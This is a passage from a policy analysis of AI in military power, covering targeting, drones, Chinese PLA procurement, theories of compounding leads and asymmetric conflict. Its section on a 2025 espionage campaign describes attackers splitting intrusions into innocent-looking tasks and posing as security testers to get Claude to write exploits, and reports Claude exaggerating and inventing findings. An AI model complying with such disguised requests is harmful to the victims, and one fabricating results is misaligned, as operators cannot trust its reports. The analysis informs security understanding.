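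Hitting targets faster is useful only if they are the right targets. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes the worry that officers who review targets at this speed will rely too much on the system. Thousands of strikes also don't guarantee the intended result. CNAS's summary of a podcast with retired general Jack Shanahan about the war lists a failed convoy operation and says Iran still had 70% of its missile force.

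Forecasts of AI's military uses extend beyond faster targeting. The NSA's cybersecurity chief expects AI to finish tasks that take days or weeks "much faster" (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*). Pruet and colleagues suggest that AI could also let one side plan further ahead than the other. They describe a trap as a move that looks good at first and turns out badly only after a certain number of further decisions. If that number is ten, a side that can see eight decisions ahead will walk into the trap, and a side that can see twelve can set it. Improving from nine to ten could therefore change a great deal, even though improving from eight to nine would change nothing. This is a theoretical reason to expect sudden effects from gradual progress, and the military operations of 2026 have not tested it.

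### Control of uncrewed vehicles

Drones have already changed warfare, but frontier models have had little to do with it. A frontier model needs far more computing hardware than a small drone can carry, and if the model runs in a data centre instead, an enemy can jam the radio link. Small, specialised models are therefore more practical for steering a drone or recognising a target on board.

A frontier model could still help from a distance by planning the movements of many vehicles or writing their control software. The closest documented example is a demonstration that Palantir published in March 2026. According to CSIS, Maven passed detections from drone sensors to an AI agent, which recommended what to do next. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, has also said that the video Google owns gives its Gemini model advantages for robotics. These are signs of interest, but they do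 not show that a frontier model has commanded a group of armed vehicles in combat.

Scharre forecasts massive swarms that shift too quickly for human defenders to respond, leading defenders to hand more decisions to machines too. But autonomous systems can fail in ways that weaken a force. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, and Scharre writes that the military then effectively stopped using it for the rest of the invasion. A better model therefore helps only if commanders trust it enough to use it.

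### Faster weapons research

The undersea sensing example from Pruet and colleagues depends on three steps. First, AI helps chemists find materials that conduct electricity without resistance at higher temperatures. Second, engineers use these materials to build very sensitive magnetic sensors that need less cooling. Third, a navy spreads the sensors across large areas of ocean to detect submarines' metal hulls. As of February 2026, AI had shown promise at the first step, but no one had confirmed a breakthrough. The paper also lists stealth coatings, code-breaking and longer-lasting drone batteries as areas where faster research would matter to armed forces.

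Experts disagree about how much AI will speed up science. Microsoft's chief executive wants to fit the next 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI could slow science if it makes good predictions from flawed theories, because researchers would keep those theories longer. Pruet and colleagues think the case for acceleration is getting stronger, but say there are very few measurements.

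A discovery also has to be turned into a weapon. Suppose a new sensor needs five years of research followed by ten years of testing, manufacture and deployment. If AI makes the research ten times faster but the later stages take as long as before, the total falls from 15 years to 10.5. The whole process would be ten times faster only if AI sped up testing, manufacture and deployment by the same factor.

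### Whether a lead compounds

There are two main theories about how much a lead in AI is worth. In one, a lead compounds because AI helps build better AI. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known version of this theory in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages "sufficient to enable" the leading project or country "to achieve complete world domination". This requires much more than the ability to win or deter a war.

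Bostrom describes the speed of progress with a simple ratio:

dI/dt = O / R

where I is the intelligence of the AI, O is the effort that goes into improving it, weighted by the quality of that effort, and R is how hard further improvement is. While people do the research, O grows slowly. Once AI does most of it, O grows with I, and if R stays constant, progress becomes exponential. If R rises fast enough, because the easy improvements run out, progress slows down instead.

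A lead of a given number of months matters more when AI progresses faster. Suppose two countries' capabilities double at the same rate, and one country is six months behind. If capabilities double every year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable. If they double every month, it is 64 times as capable. For this reason, Bostrom thinks a single project is likely to gain a decisive strategic advantage if the transition to superintelligence takes days or weeks, and much less likely if it takes years. The transition would have to be very quick for an American lead of five to eight months to give that kind of advantage.

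Some evidence supports the feedback loop. Anthropic said in mid-2026 that Claude was helping to build its successors faster than the company had expected, according to Tom's Hardware. Mythos Preview shows that progress can be abrupt, at least in one field. Pruet and colleagues write that a model's abilities in mathematics, coding and writing have tended to improve together, so the first lab to cross one important threshold may be the first to cross many.

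But if leads were already compounding strongly, the gap between American and Chinese models should be growing, and estimates since 2023 show no clear growth. Chinese labs can also use AI for research, and they can learn from American models through distillation. The gap might still widen later, and it might already be wider among unreleased models. A country that did pull far ahead would then have to turn its models into usable force before other countries, including those with nuclear weapons, could react.

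### Whether adoption matters more

Under the other theory, power goes to the country that makes the best use of a technology, which may not be the country that invented it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz set out a military version of this theory in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argues that whether a military adopts an innovation depends on how much money the innovation requires and how much the organisation has to change. He calls the ability to meet these demands adoption capacity. Britain's navy pioneered the aircraft carrier, for example, but the American and Japanese navies did more to reorganise their fleets around it.

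Frontier AI is expensive to develop but fairly cheap to use, so Horowitz's theory implies that a rich country will find it harder to reorganise its military than to pay for AI. The Army's targeting exercises illustrate this. If 20 people can do the work of 2,000, the Army can benefit only by changing its career paths, training and chains of command, and many officers may have reasons to resist.

Jeffrey Ding, also a political scientist, applies a similar idea to whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He studies general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, that are useful in almost every industry. He argues that countries rise by spreading such a technology widely over decades, which depends more on having many ordinary engineers than on having a few brilliant inventors. Germany led the United States in important areas of science in the late nineteenth century,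 but the United States spread machine-based manufacturing more widely and gained more from it. In a 2023 article, Ding and Allan Dafoe found that electricity's effects on armed forces were broad but slow to arrive, and they expect AI to follow a similar pattern.

Both theories allow that AI will strongly affect military power, but they differ on what a government should want from a frontier AI lab. If leads compound, the newest model matters most, and a few months' delay could be dangerous. If adoption matters more, a government may gain more from engineers who help its forces use last year's model. Ding's theory is based on technologies that could not improve themselves or do the work of the engineers who spread them, so AI could be an exception.

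### Weeks or years to reach the field

Anthropic claims that a new AI capability can reach the field in weeks. If so, even a short lead could be useful in war, and the delays that Horowitz and Ding emphasise would matter less.

Reports described the NSA using Mythos Preview within two weeks of its announcement, which fits the claim. The change in Maven was slower but took months at most, which is fast for military equipment. The Pentagon fell out with Anthropic in February and March 2026, and by mid-June the government had told a court that Grok was running in Maven. In both cases, a supplier could install the software in an organisation that already had the computers, data and trained users.

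Building that organisation took much longer. The Pentagon founded Project Maven in 2017 but did not decide until March 2026 to make the Maven Smart System a program of record, which gives it a permanent place in the budget. Responsibility for the project moved between offices several times. Michael said the Pentagon could not simply switch on other companies' models after its dispute with Anthropic, because connecting a model to classified systems takes a lot of work. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found that the Pentagon still had no framework to guide its wider effort to link its forces through shared data, and that the services were duplicating one another's work. Scharre blames slow bureaucracy and purchasing, along with resistance to change, for holding back AI, and expects the transformation of warfare to take decades.

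A short lead in AI could plausibly become military power through upgrades to software that a force already uses, but much less plausibly through new vehicles, sensors or ways of organising an army. A lead of a few months could matter in cyber operations and intelligence analysis, where a new model can replace an old one. That lead would probably be gone before a shipyard or drone factory had built anything that depended on it.

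Access to a model can also end abruptly. In June 2026 the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic's newest models, and some NSA analysts learned that they would lose Mythos 5. According to Defense One, an official quoted by The Economist's defence editor said the agency's security testers had also lost Mythos.

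## How China's military uses AI

The best Chinese models are only months behind American ones, but that matters in a war only if China's military, the PLA, uses them. The PLA wants AI for tasks as different as finding submarines and predicting unrest abroad, and it has published thousands of tenders for it since 2023. Outsiders know far less about what AI the PLA has in service than about what it wants.

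### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese leaders divide the PLA's modernisation into three overlapping phases. Mechanisation supplied the ships, tanks and aircraft it once lacked, and informatisation networked them so they could share data. In the third phase, intelligentisation, the PLA wants AI to analyse that data, help commanders decide what to do, and control some vehicles and weapons. The PLA calls war fought this way "intelligentised warfare".

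The concept builds on PLA doctrine, which holds that success in war depends on having better information than the enemy, according to *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The PLA therefore plans to paralyse an opponent by striking the systems that link its forces, such as communication networks, sensors and command centres. For example, it might leave most of a fleet afloat but disable the satellites and data links that the ships need to find targets. AI would help the PLA identify these weak points and strike them before the enemy could adapt.

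*China's AI Arsenal*, an article in *Foreign Affairs*, reports that Beijing expects whichever military adopts AI better will gain a major advantage in future wars (Bresnick, Probasco and McFaul 2026). Chinese strategists therefore accept something close to the first premise of the argument that AI companies should support military deterrence.

China's 2017 AI plan called for AI to support command, war-gaming and defence equipment. *WarWolves* (2026), a memo from the Washington think tank FDD, quotes Xi Jinping promising the 2022 Communist Party congress to "speed up the development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities". Doctrine has moved more slowly, and in 2024 the PLA was still working out the theory and operational concepts for intelligentized warfare, according to the Pentagon's latest annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People’s Republic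 of China 2025* (2025).

### Military-civil fusion

China's state-owned defence companies have struggled to develop AI, so the PLA looks for it in the civilian economy under a policy called military-civil fusion. The policy aims to move technology and resources between the civilian and military sectors. *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) traces it to 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged defence companies to make civilian goods to help the economy. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and Xi made it a national strategy in 2015. Xi also wants civilian companies and universities to strengthen the military. The government encourages them with research funding, conferences, state laboratories and industrial parks, and it has tried to make defence contracts easier for newcomers to win. Officials now use the term "military-civil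 fusion" less often in public, but their goals seem unchanged.

McFaul and colleagues collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. They identified 1,560 winners and looked up the ownership of the 338 that had won at least two. Nearly three-quarters of the 338 were companies that report no state ownership, most of them fairly new. These companies won 764 contracts, more than either state-owned companies or research institutions did. However, eleven of the fifteen most successful bidders were state-owned companies or research institutions with ties to the defence sector.

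The researchers relied on what each company reports about itself, so some of the seemingly private companies may have hidden links to the state. The sums were also small. The 2,090 notices with a price add up to $535.5 million, or about $256,000 per contract, whereas the Pentagon estimates China's total defence spending at $304 billion to $377 billion for 2024 alone. The notices leave out classified work, so they cannot show how much the PLA spends on AI. They are better evidence that private companies have been able to enter the market.

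### What the PLA asks for

Tenders give more detail about the products. Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 tenders from the same two years. They used keywords and an OpenAI model to find those related to AI, translated them with the model, and read a large subset themselves, checking the translations against the Chinese. They counted any tender that might involve AI, hardware for it or the collection of data, so the total is not a count of AI weapons. None of the tenders was for a major weapons system. Most had small budgets, and suppliers often had only three to six months to deliver, which suggests that the PLA was buying prototypes. The researchers did not count tenders by purpose, and the originals are no longer online, so others cannot easily check how typical their examples are.

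Many of the examples are decision-support systems, software that gathers information and helps a commander choose what to do. One PLA customer wanted a system to record the time, place and circumstances of certain kinds of events and predict how they would develop. Others wanted to combine data from satellites, drones and radar to find and track targets. Many requests were for systems that recognise submarines from sonar data, an area where the PLA worries about American superiority. The PLA also asked for a deepfake system that would draw on material in at least ten languages. Bresnick and colleagues contrast the PLA with the Pentagon, whose projects focus on planning and managing forces. The PLA wants help with those tasks too, but it also wants AI to follow political opinion in other countries and manipulate what its adversaries believe.

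The PLA has asked for robotic dogs, humanoid robots and large numbers of small, cheap drones. Bresnick and colleagues write that the PLA is developing drone swarms that can identify and track an adversary and coordinate attacks. One tender was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. CETC, a state-owned electronics company, claims one person can already control a swarm of 96 drones, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *China's Civil-Military Drone Fusion* (2026). CETC's engineers said in a state media video that the drones could complete a mission together "even with zero signal".

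American assessments of Chinese drones are less favourable. The Department of War describes the AI features that Chinese companies advertised at the Zhuhai air show in November 2024 as "aspirational" or "modest". Uncrewed systems generally still needed people to program fixed targets, fly them remotely or give them extensive instructions. The department has a reason to stress the Chinese threat when it asks Congress for money, so its unflattering description is more credible. The Washington Times (2025) reports that a US Air Force think tank also found the PLA had not "fully realized" its swarms, although it thought the PLA might use them in a near-term conflict. Both assessments predate CETC's claim, and the technology may have improved since, but a video on state media doesn't show how well the drones would perform against jamming and air defences.

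A tender shows what a military wants, and a contract shows what it has agreed to pay for. Probasco and colleagues acknowledge that neither shows that the product worked or that any unit uses it.

### DeepSeek and other commercial models

*DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, an October 2025 paper from the Jamestown Foundation, an American research group, reports dozens of PLA procurement documents from the previous six months that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek's models. Private companies had won most of the contracts to build these tools. The documents were a tiny share of the notices on the PLA's procurement site, which publishes around 25,000 a day.

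McFaul and Bresnick describe some of the 2025 tenders in *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. In August a PLA unit asked for a DeepSeek system that could translate, extract key information, analyse flight paths and compare images. Another customer wanted DeepSeek to help control a group of uncrewed vehicles. The PLA has also sought models from Alibaba and the speech-recognition company iFlytek. McFaul and Bresnick write that the PLA is "actively adopting" commercial language models, but also that public documents do not allow comprehensive claims about adoption. The tenders support that caution better than they support the claim of active adoption.

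The most direct report of use comes from a senior engineer at the Shenyang Aircraft Design Institute who helped develop the J-15 and J-35 fighters. He said in 2025 that his team was using DeepSeek, which is evidence of use in aircraft research but not in combat units. The Jamestown Foundation reports that some pilot projects have begun, but calls adoption "nascent".

The PLA can use DeepSeek's models without the company's cooperation because they are open-weight. A Chinese lab cannot take back a model it has already released this way, whereas an American lab that sells only access to its models can refuse to supply the Pentagon.

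Researchers at Chinese military institutions disagree about how useful DeepSeek is. In a 2025 conference paper cited by the Jamestown Foundation, Li Wei and three colleagues at the National University of Defense Technology claim that DeepSeek's design cuts the energy needed for training by roughly 40% compared with models similar to GPT-4. They present it as a way to improve military command. Ma Yuexuan and two co-authors argue in the journal *Aerospace Technology* that DeepSeek is about one-eighth the size of GPT-4, which makes it small enough to run on platforms such as drones. But Wang Pengfei and two colleagues at the PLA's artillery and air defence academy consider DeepSeek's R1 model too large for small autonomous vehicles. Wang's team is probably right, since even a model one-eighth the size of GPT-4 needs far more memory than a small drone carries. Chinese evaluations have also found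 that another DeepSeek model, V3, sometimes assigned targets too aggressively.

American models may also be helping China's military. *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defense systems* (Baptista, 2026) reports that Chinese researchers have used models from OpenAI and Anthropic to train AI for defence. If so, distillation helps the military directly as well as through China's commercial labs.

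### Chips, experience and trust

McFaul and Bresnick count hundreds of PLA tenders for American-designed AI hardware between 2023 and 2026. In May 2025, they report, a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, which the United States does not allow companies to export to China. Sixteen chips would suit a research project rather than the training of a frontier model, and the researchers cannot tell how many chips the PLA received. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whose company wants to sell chips to China, has said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips because of security concerns, but the tenders suggest otherwise. Many other tenders require Chinese technology, but the PLA would have little reason to ask for banned chips if Chinese ones met all its needs.

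Military AI also needs data that is not available on the internet, such as classified images of weapons and the signals that particular radars emit. Forces gather some of this data by fighting, and the PLA has little recent experience of war. *Peace Disease* (Jones, Heginbotham and Byman, 2026), a CSIS assessment of the PLA's readiness, finds that China has not fought a major war since its border conflict with Vietnam nearly 50 years ago, when it performed "relatively poorly", according to Fortune's summary in *China’s military suffers from 'peace disease' despite massive spending on weapons* (Ma, 2026). The PLA tries to learn from other countries' wars instead. It is studying how both sides use AI and drones in Ukraine, and it has asked for software to translate Ukrainian documents quickly. But it cannot practise in combat this way, whereas American forces have used Maven in their own operations.

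Inexperience also explains part of the PLA's interest in AI. Bresnick and colleagues write that Chinese leaders do not trust their military's chain of command and worry that it could not keep up in a fast-moving conflict. They hope that decision-support systems will make up for weak officers, but a weak officer is also less likely to notice when a system recommends something foolish. AI may be more helpful with narrower shortages. DefenseScoop's *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs* (2025) quotes an earlier Pentagon report, which said PLA researchers have complained that the military lacks people with the language skills and cultural knowledge to write convincing propaganda for foreigners. Language models can already do much of that work.

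Xi's purges have made the command less stable. According to *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report* (Erickson, 2025), the Pentagon's 2025 report lists widespread removals of generals and admirals, some of them previously unknown to the public. In July 2024 the Party also called for more investigations into collusion between the public and private sectors. Officers who fear investigators have a reason to avoid unfamiliar suppliers, which would work against military-civil fusion. But new commanders who owe their posts to Xi may push his priorities harder. It is not clear which effect is stronger.

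### How Beijing describes its aims and reads American policy

China describes its military aims in defensive terms. It wants a "world-class" military by 2049 that can "resolutely safeguard" its sovereignty, security and development. But it regards self-governing Taiwan as Chinese territory, so it could describe even an invasion as safeguarding sovereignty. According to the US Department of War, China expects to be able to fight and win a war over Taiwan by the end of 2027.

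China also says that it "always advocates the peaceful use of outer space", but the PLA has issued tenders for algorithms to detect and track satellites. Probasco and colleagues caution that the Chinese word for "target" in these tenders can also mean an object under observation.

The Pentagon reports that Beijing believes America's two main parties agree on containing China's rise. Chinese officials have condemned American export controls as an attempt to suppress China's economic and technological development. In a press release that CSET translated, they also rejected the accusation that Chinese companies distilled American models. Some PLA researchers see DeepSeek's success as a partial answer to American pressure, because its models can run on less advanced Chinese chips.

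The Pentagon is interpreting a rival's beliefs, but Chinese military writings support part of its account. *PRC Concepts for UAV Swarms in Future Warfare* (2025), from the American research organisation CNA, reviews Chinese publications on drones from 2019 to 2024. It concludes that China, which had long lagged behind the leading military powers in this field, wants to speed up its work on swarms partly because it feels threatened by American progress. American officials give a similar reason for their own drone programmes.

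### Parity, catching up or ambition

There is no public evidence that the PLA has matched American forces in its use of AI. The United States has used AI-assisted targeting against thousands of targets in a real war, while the evidence for China consists mostly of tenders, small contracts and companies' claims. Some of this difference is due to Chinese secrecy and to the fact that China has not been at war. Much of the evidence is also out of date. CSET's two large datasets end in 2024 and the Pentagon's report mostly describes that year, before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

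The strongest argument that China is catching up is the PLA's ability to experiment. It can try many products quickly, buy from private companies and use open models that are only months behind the frontier. Bresnick and colleagues expect this approach to keep the gap between the two militaries narrow, although they think the United States still has critical advantages in computing power, talent and operational experience. To keep the gap narrow, the PLA has to turn its prototypes into equipment that ordinary units can use in battle, and there is little public evidence that it has. China's intention to match the United States is well documented, but the evidence so far points to early military adoption of AI rather than a force that has nearly caught up.

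## What makes an AI-enabled conflict asymmetric

A country that is behind in military AI is not necessarily defenceless. But the argument that AI companies should support military deterrence assumes that a side without comparable AI could not defend itself against a side that has it. People often call such a conflict "asymmetric", but the word has three meanings. In an asymmetry of power, a weak side fights a strong one. In an asymmetry of method, one side avoids its enemy's strengths and strikes cheaply at weak points. In an asymmetry of access, only one side has a particular capability. The assumption is about access, but many of the usual examples, such as cheap drones and AI-assisted hacking, are mainly about method.

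### Why strong states lose to weak ones

In *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, Mack (1975) sought to explain why industrial powers had begun to lose to much weaker opponents. France had controlled Indochina for more than sixty years with a locally based army of 15,000. After the Vietnamese began a guerrilla war in 1946, nearly 200,000 French troops could not hold Indochina, and 500,000 American troops later failed in Vietnam.

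Mack argues that the two sides have different amounts at stake. The war is total for insurgents under occupation but limited for the foreign power, because the insurgents cannot invade its homeland. The foreign power therefore commits only part of its strength. Even in 1968, the American troops in Vietnam were less than a quarter of one per cent of the American population. As losses rise and victory does not come, opposition grows at home until the government withdraws, often without having lost militarily. The insurgents have to survive long enough for that, so they must refuse to fight on the enemy's terms and have somewhere to hide, such as a forest, a city or a friendly population.

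Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, objects that strong states sometimes care a great deal about distant wars. Britain, for example, believed its empire depended on the outcome of the South African War. He argues that who wins depends mainly on how the two sides' strategies interact. A direct strategy attacks the enemy's armed forces to destroy its capacity to fight. An indirect strategy attacks its will, through guerrilla warfare or violence against civilians. The stronger side should win quickly if both use the same approach, but if they use opposite approaches, the weaker side can avoid the stronger side's power and prolong the war.

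To test this, Arreguín-Toft examined wars from 1800 to 1998. He measured power by multiplying each side's armed forces by its population, then halved the strong side's figure because strong states have other commitments. He included a war if the strong side was still at least five times as powerful. In Vietnam the ratio was about 53 to 1. Weak sides won nearly 30% of these wars. Strong sides won 76% of the wars in which both sides used the same approach, but weak sides won 63% of those in which the approaches were opposite. Wars with opposite approaches also lasted longer, averaging 4.9 years compared with 2.7. He counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the strong side, which makes weak sides look more successful.

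Weak sides have also won more often over time. According to the French Ministry of Defence's *How the Weak Win Wars. A theory of asymmetric conflict* (2013), a summary of Arreguín-Toft's later book, weak sides' share of victories rose from 12% in 1800–1849 to 51% in 1950–1999. Strategy seems to explain only part of this rise. Wars in which the two sides used opposite approaches grew from 6% to 22% of the total, but at the average success rates in the 2001 article, that change would have raised weak sides' share of victories only from about 26% to 33%. Factors such as nationalism and the spread of modern small arms may account for much of the rest.

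These wars show that a much weaker side can defend itself, but often only through years of fighting on its own land. AI could make Mack's explanation less applicable, because AI surveillance might find guerrillas in their hiding places and drones might spare an invader the casualties that turn its public against a war. The United States and China are too close in strength to fit Arreguín-Toft's definition. China and Taiwan would fit it, but Beijing regards Taiwan as its own territory, so it would be unlikely to treat a war there as a minor commitment.

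### Method and access

Both weak and strong sides can use asymmetric methods. Scharre (2026) describes in *Foreign Affairs* how Ukraine sank 13 ships of Russia's Black Sea Fleet in two years with anti-ship missiles and explosive drone boats. A $300,000 boat can cripple a warship that costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Russia, the stronger side, sends cheap drones that Ukraine has often had to stop with expensive missiles. Mukhina (2026) reports in *“We need asymmetric effect,” Defense Minister Khmara says* that Ukraine is funding its own missiles and radars to reduce this cost. The PLA's plan to disable an enemy's satellites and data links, rather than sink its whole fleet, is also an asymmetric method.

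Colonial conquest is a closer parallel to the premise. Mack cites Mao Zedong's comment on British victories in Sudan and Italian victories in Abyssinia, where local forces had inferior weapons. Mao thought such forces were certain to lose if they fought a modern army on that army's terms. This resembles Amodei's comparison of a war between humans and mice, except that Mao's condition implies the weaker side could avoid defeat by fighting differently.

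Large differences in access have been uncommon in more recent wars. Scharre cites a study by the political scientist Stephen Biddle, who found that the average technological gap between opponents in land wars from 1956 to 1992 was less than three years. Scharre expects AI to spread even faster, and thinks that within a few months China's military will have models as capable as those the United States used against Iran. If so, gaps in access to AI will be short, but even a short gap could be dangerous if the capability were powerful enough and its owner acted before the other side caught up.

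One test of whether a conflict supports the premise is to ask whether a stronger frontier model would have solved the defender's problem.

### Cheap drones against costly interceptors

Iran's Shahed drone flies to a target and explodes on it. Scharre puts its price at $35,000, or $7,000 according to some recent estimates. Delo.ua's article on Ukraine's interceptor drone market, *До 50 разів дешевше за “Шахед”*, gives a range of $20,000 to $50,000. A Patriot interceptor missile costs about $4 million. Cheaper interceptors include the American Coyote and Merops, and the $1,000 Ukrainian drones that Livingstone (2026) describes in *These are Ukraine’s $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy*.

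The table below shows what a defender spends for each dollar that the attacker spends, if one interceptor destroys one drone.

| Interceptor | Unit price | Cost per attacker's dollar, $35,000 Shahed | Cost per attacker's dollar, $7,000 Shahed | Source of interceptor price |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---|
| Patriot | $4 million | $114 | $571 | Scharre |
| Coyote | $125,000 | $3.57 | $17.86 | Scharre |
| Merops | $15,000 | $0.43 | $2.14 | Scharre |
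| Ukrainian interceptor drone | $1,000 | $0.03 | $0.14 | Livingstone |

Interceptors sometimes miss, which raises the cost of each kill. Against a $35,000 drone, Merops has to hit more than 43% of the time for the defender to spend less than the attacker, compared with 3% for a $1,000 interceptor.

These ratios leave out the value of the drone's target. In 2026, Iranian missiles destroyed an American E-3 radar aircraft worth $300 million. A $4 million interceptor would be worth firing for even a 2% chance of saving such an aircraft, if the defender had enough interceptors left. But by June the United States had used roughly half its Patriot missiles in the war with Iran. In November it approved the sale of 500 Patriot interceptors to Ukraine for $2.1 billion, with deliveries only after 2030, according to *Why Ukraine's new Patriot deal won't solve its biggest air defense problem?* (Mukhina,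 2026). If Ukraine had nothing cheaper to fire, 500 drones costing $17.5 million in total could use up the whole order.

Ukraine makes four million drones a year, according to Scharre, while the US Army is acquiring only 50,000. Russia has made tens of thousands based on Iranian designs. These figures are not directly comparable, because the Russian one excludes other designs and the American one excludes the other armed services. Still, Ukraine makes 80 times as many drones as the US Army is acquiring, with an economy about 1/140 the size of America's. Scharre blames a defence industry that builds small numbers of expensive weapons, and a reluctance to depend on the Chinese company that dominates the market for small drones. The Pentagon has committed more than $1 billion to produce 340,000 drones by 2027, or about $3,000 each, and the Army wants at least a million by 2028.

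Russia has responded to cheap interceptors with faster drones. Its jet-powered models can fly at 650 km/h, but they lack the low price that was the main advantage of earlier ones, according to Meduza's *Putin claims that Ukraine has no ‘antidote’ to Russia’s new jet-powered drones* (2026). President Zelenskyy claims that captured documents show Russia planning to spend $12 billion on jet drones and similar weapons in 2027, according to Zoria's *Ukraine’s jet-drone kill rate just hit 55%* (2026). Shooting one down can cost from $2,000 to $4 million, according to a Ukrainian war charity cited in Mukhina's *Ukraine’s top war charity names only way to save* (2026).

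A stronger frontier model would not have solved the cost problem. It might have helped design an interceptor or decide which one to launch, but it could not have replaced the factories needed to make them. The United States had the best models in the world during the war with Iran, yet it asked Ukraine for help with cheap interceptors after it and its allies fired billions of dollars' worth of missiles in three days. In NV's *Mass-producing affordable drone interceptors is Ukraine's next major hurdle*, a Ukrainian member of parliament says engineers can design interceptors that fly fast enough to catch the jet drones, but making them cheaply in large numbers is difficult.

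AI lets many Ukrainian drones steer themselves for the last several hundred metres if jamming cuts the link to the pilot, but this takes only a small, specialised model. The swarm Amodei describes might overwhelm defences that lack comparable AI, but the drone wars in Ukraine and Iran are not evidence that it would.

### The cyber espionage campaign of 2025

In September 2025, Anthropic discovered that hackers were using Claude to spy on organisations in several countries. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group attacked about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions.

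A human operator chose a target. The group's software then divided the attack into small tasks, such as scanning a network or testing a password, and assigned them to copies of Claude. Each task looked legitimate on its own, and the operators pretended to work for security companies that were testing defences. Claude mapped the target's systems, looked for flaws and wrote code to exploit them. A human had to approve the move from exploration to attack, the use of stolen passwords to go deeper into the network, and the final choice of data to take. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human for two to ten minutes.

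Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It bases this on the pace, volume and pattern of requests, which reached several operations per second. It did not publish a calculation or its evidence for attributing the hacking to the Chinese state. According to The New York Times, a Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesman denied that China supports hacking.

Outside experts disputed how autonomous the attack was. The security researcher Daniel Card called the report a "marketing stunt", according to heise's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*, while Kevin Beaumont complained that Anthropic had not released the digital traces others would need to look for the attackers. In Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack*, the cybersecurity professor Katerina Mitrokotsa describes the operation as advanced automation under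 human direction and says existing software could achieve similar efficiencies. Mike Wilkes, who teaches at Columbia University and New York University, considers the attacks trivial but is alarmed that AI did so much of the coordination. Anthropic's account supports some of these doubts. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, including passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results. The group also relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools.

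Even if Claude did 90% of the work in the campaign, the hackers had no special access to AI, since they used a commercial American model. Their advantage was that an attacker needs only one neglected weakness, while a defender has to protect everything. *China's AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, concludes that democracies are "dangerously unprepared". That may be true of their security practices, but the campaign does not show that they lacked comparable AI.

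A stronger model might have helped the targets find and fix their weaknesses first, if they had used it. But the American lead did not protect them, and in this case the attackers benefited from it. Anthropic was able to ban the accounts it identified because it controlled access to Claude. It could not have done the same to hackers running an open-weight model on their own computers.

### One side alone with a model that finds flaws

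Suppose country A has a model that can find and exploit software flaws at scale, and country B has nothing comparable. Claude Mythos Preview has made a model like A's realistic. Suppose B's government depends on software with 1,000 undiscovered flaws, and A's model finds 400 of them. B cannot fix flaws it does not know about, so A has up to 400 ways into its systems.

B then obtains a model that also finds 400 flaws. If each model finds a random selection, B will discover about 160 of the flaws A has found, leaving A with 240 that B hasn't found. If B's model finds 900, A is left with about 40. The overlap could be larger, because two similar models would probably find many of the same flaws. A comparable model therefore greatly reduces A's advantage but may not remove it, because one remaining flaw in an important system may be enough to preserve it.

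A would also face a dilemma if both countries used the same software. If A asked the developer to fix a flaw, B could install the same fix. If A kept the flaw secret so that it could attack B, its own systems would remain exposed to anyone else who found it. B could limit the damage by disconnecting its most important systems from the internet and keeping offline backups, but this would not help B find the flaws.

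The advantage might not last long. According to Scharre, Anthropic's Jack Clark estimated in April 2026 that the cyber capabilities of the best models at that time would be openly available within 12 to 18 months. But an attacker can use a temporary advantage to gain lasting access. In the 2025 campaign, Claude created a hidden account in a victim's system, and the hackers seem to have passed their access to other teams. If A did the same, B would have to find the intruders as well as fix the flaws, even after it had its own model.

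This example is the strongest support for the premise because, unlike with the drones, a stronger frontier model would give the defender much of what it lacked. Even without one, B might still have some defense, since it could have working weapons and command systems isolated from outside networks. B's armed forces also would not have to be the ones using the model. Much of the vulnerable software would be civilian, and AI companies could help by giving its developers early access. Anthropic and OpenAI have already restricted some of their strongest cyber tools to selected users for this reason.

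### Whether AI helps the weaker side more

A common objection is that AI could help the weaker side more than the stronger one. Scharre argues that drones and AI let small states and armed groups do damage that once required a much larger military. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) similarly says that in hacking, AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state-sponsored groups and individuals. In its cases, several criminals and an activist with stolen access to AI models sustained attacks on many victims that would have needed many skilled people a year earlier.

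These cases are good evidence that AI makes some attacks easier. But Anthropic chose them because they were notable, so they do not show how often AI makes such a difference, or that individuals gain more than states. The same report describes a group, apparently linked to Russian intelligence, that used AI to rebuild its malicious software whenever security products detected it. A wealthy state can run many more copies of a model than an individual can, and Scharre himself expects total computing power to determine a country's strength in AI. AI may therefore help weak attackers cause serious harm while favouring strong states in a long war.

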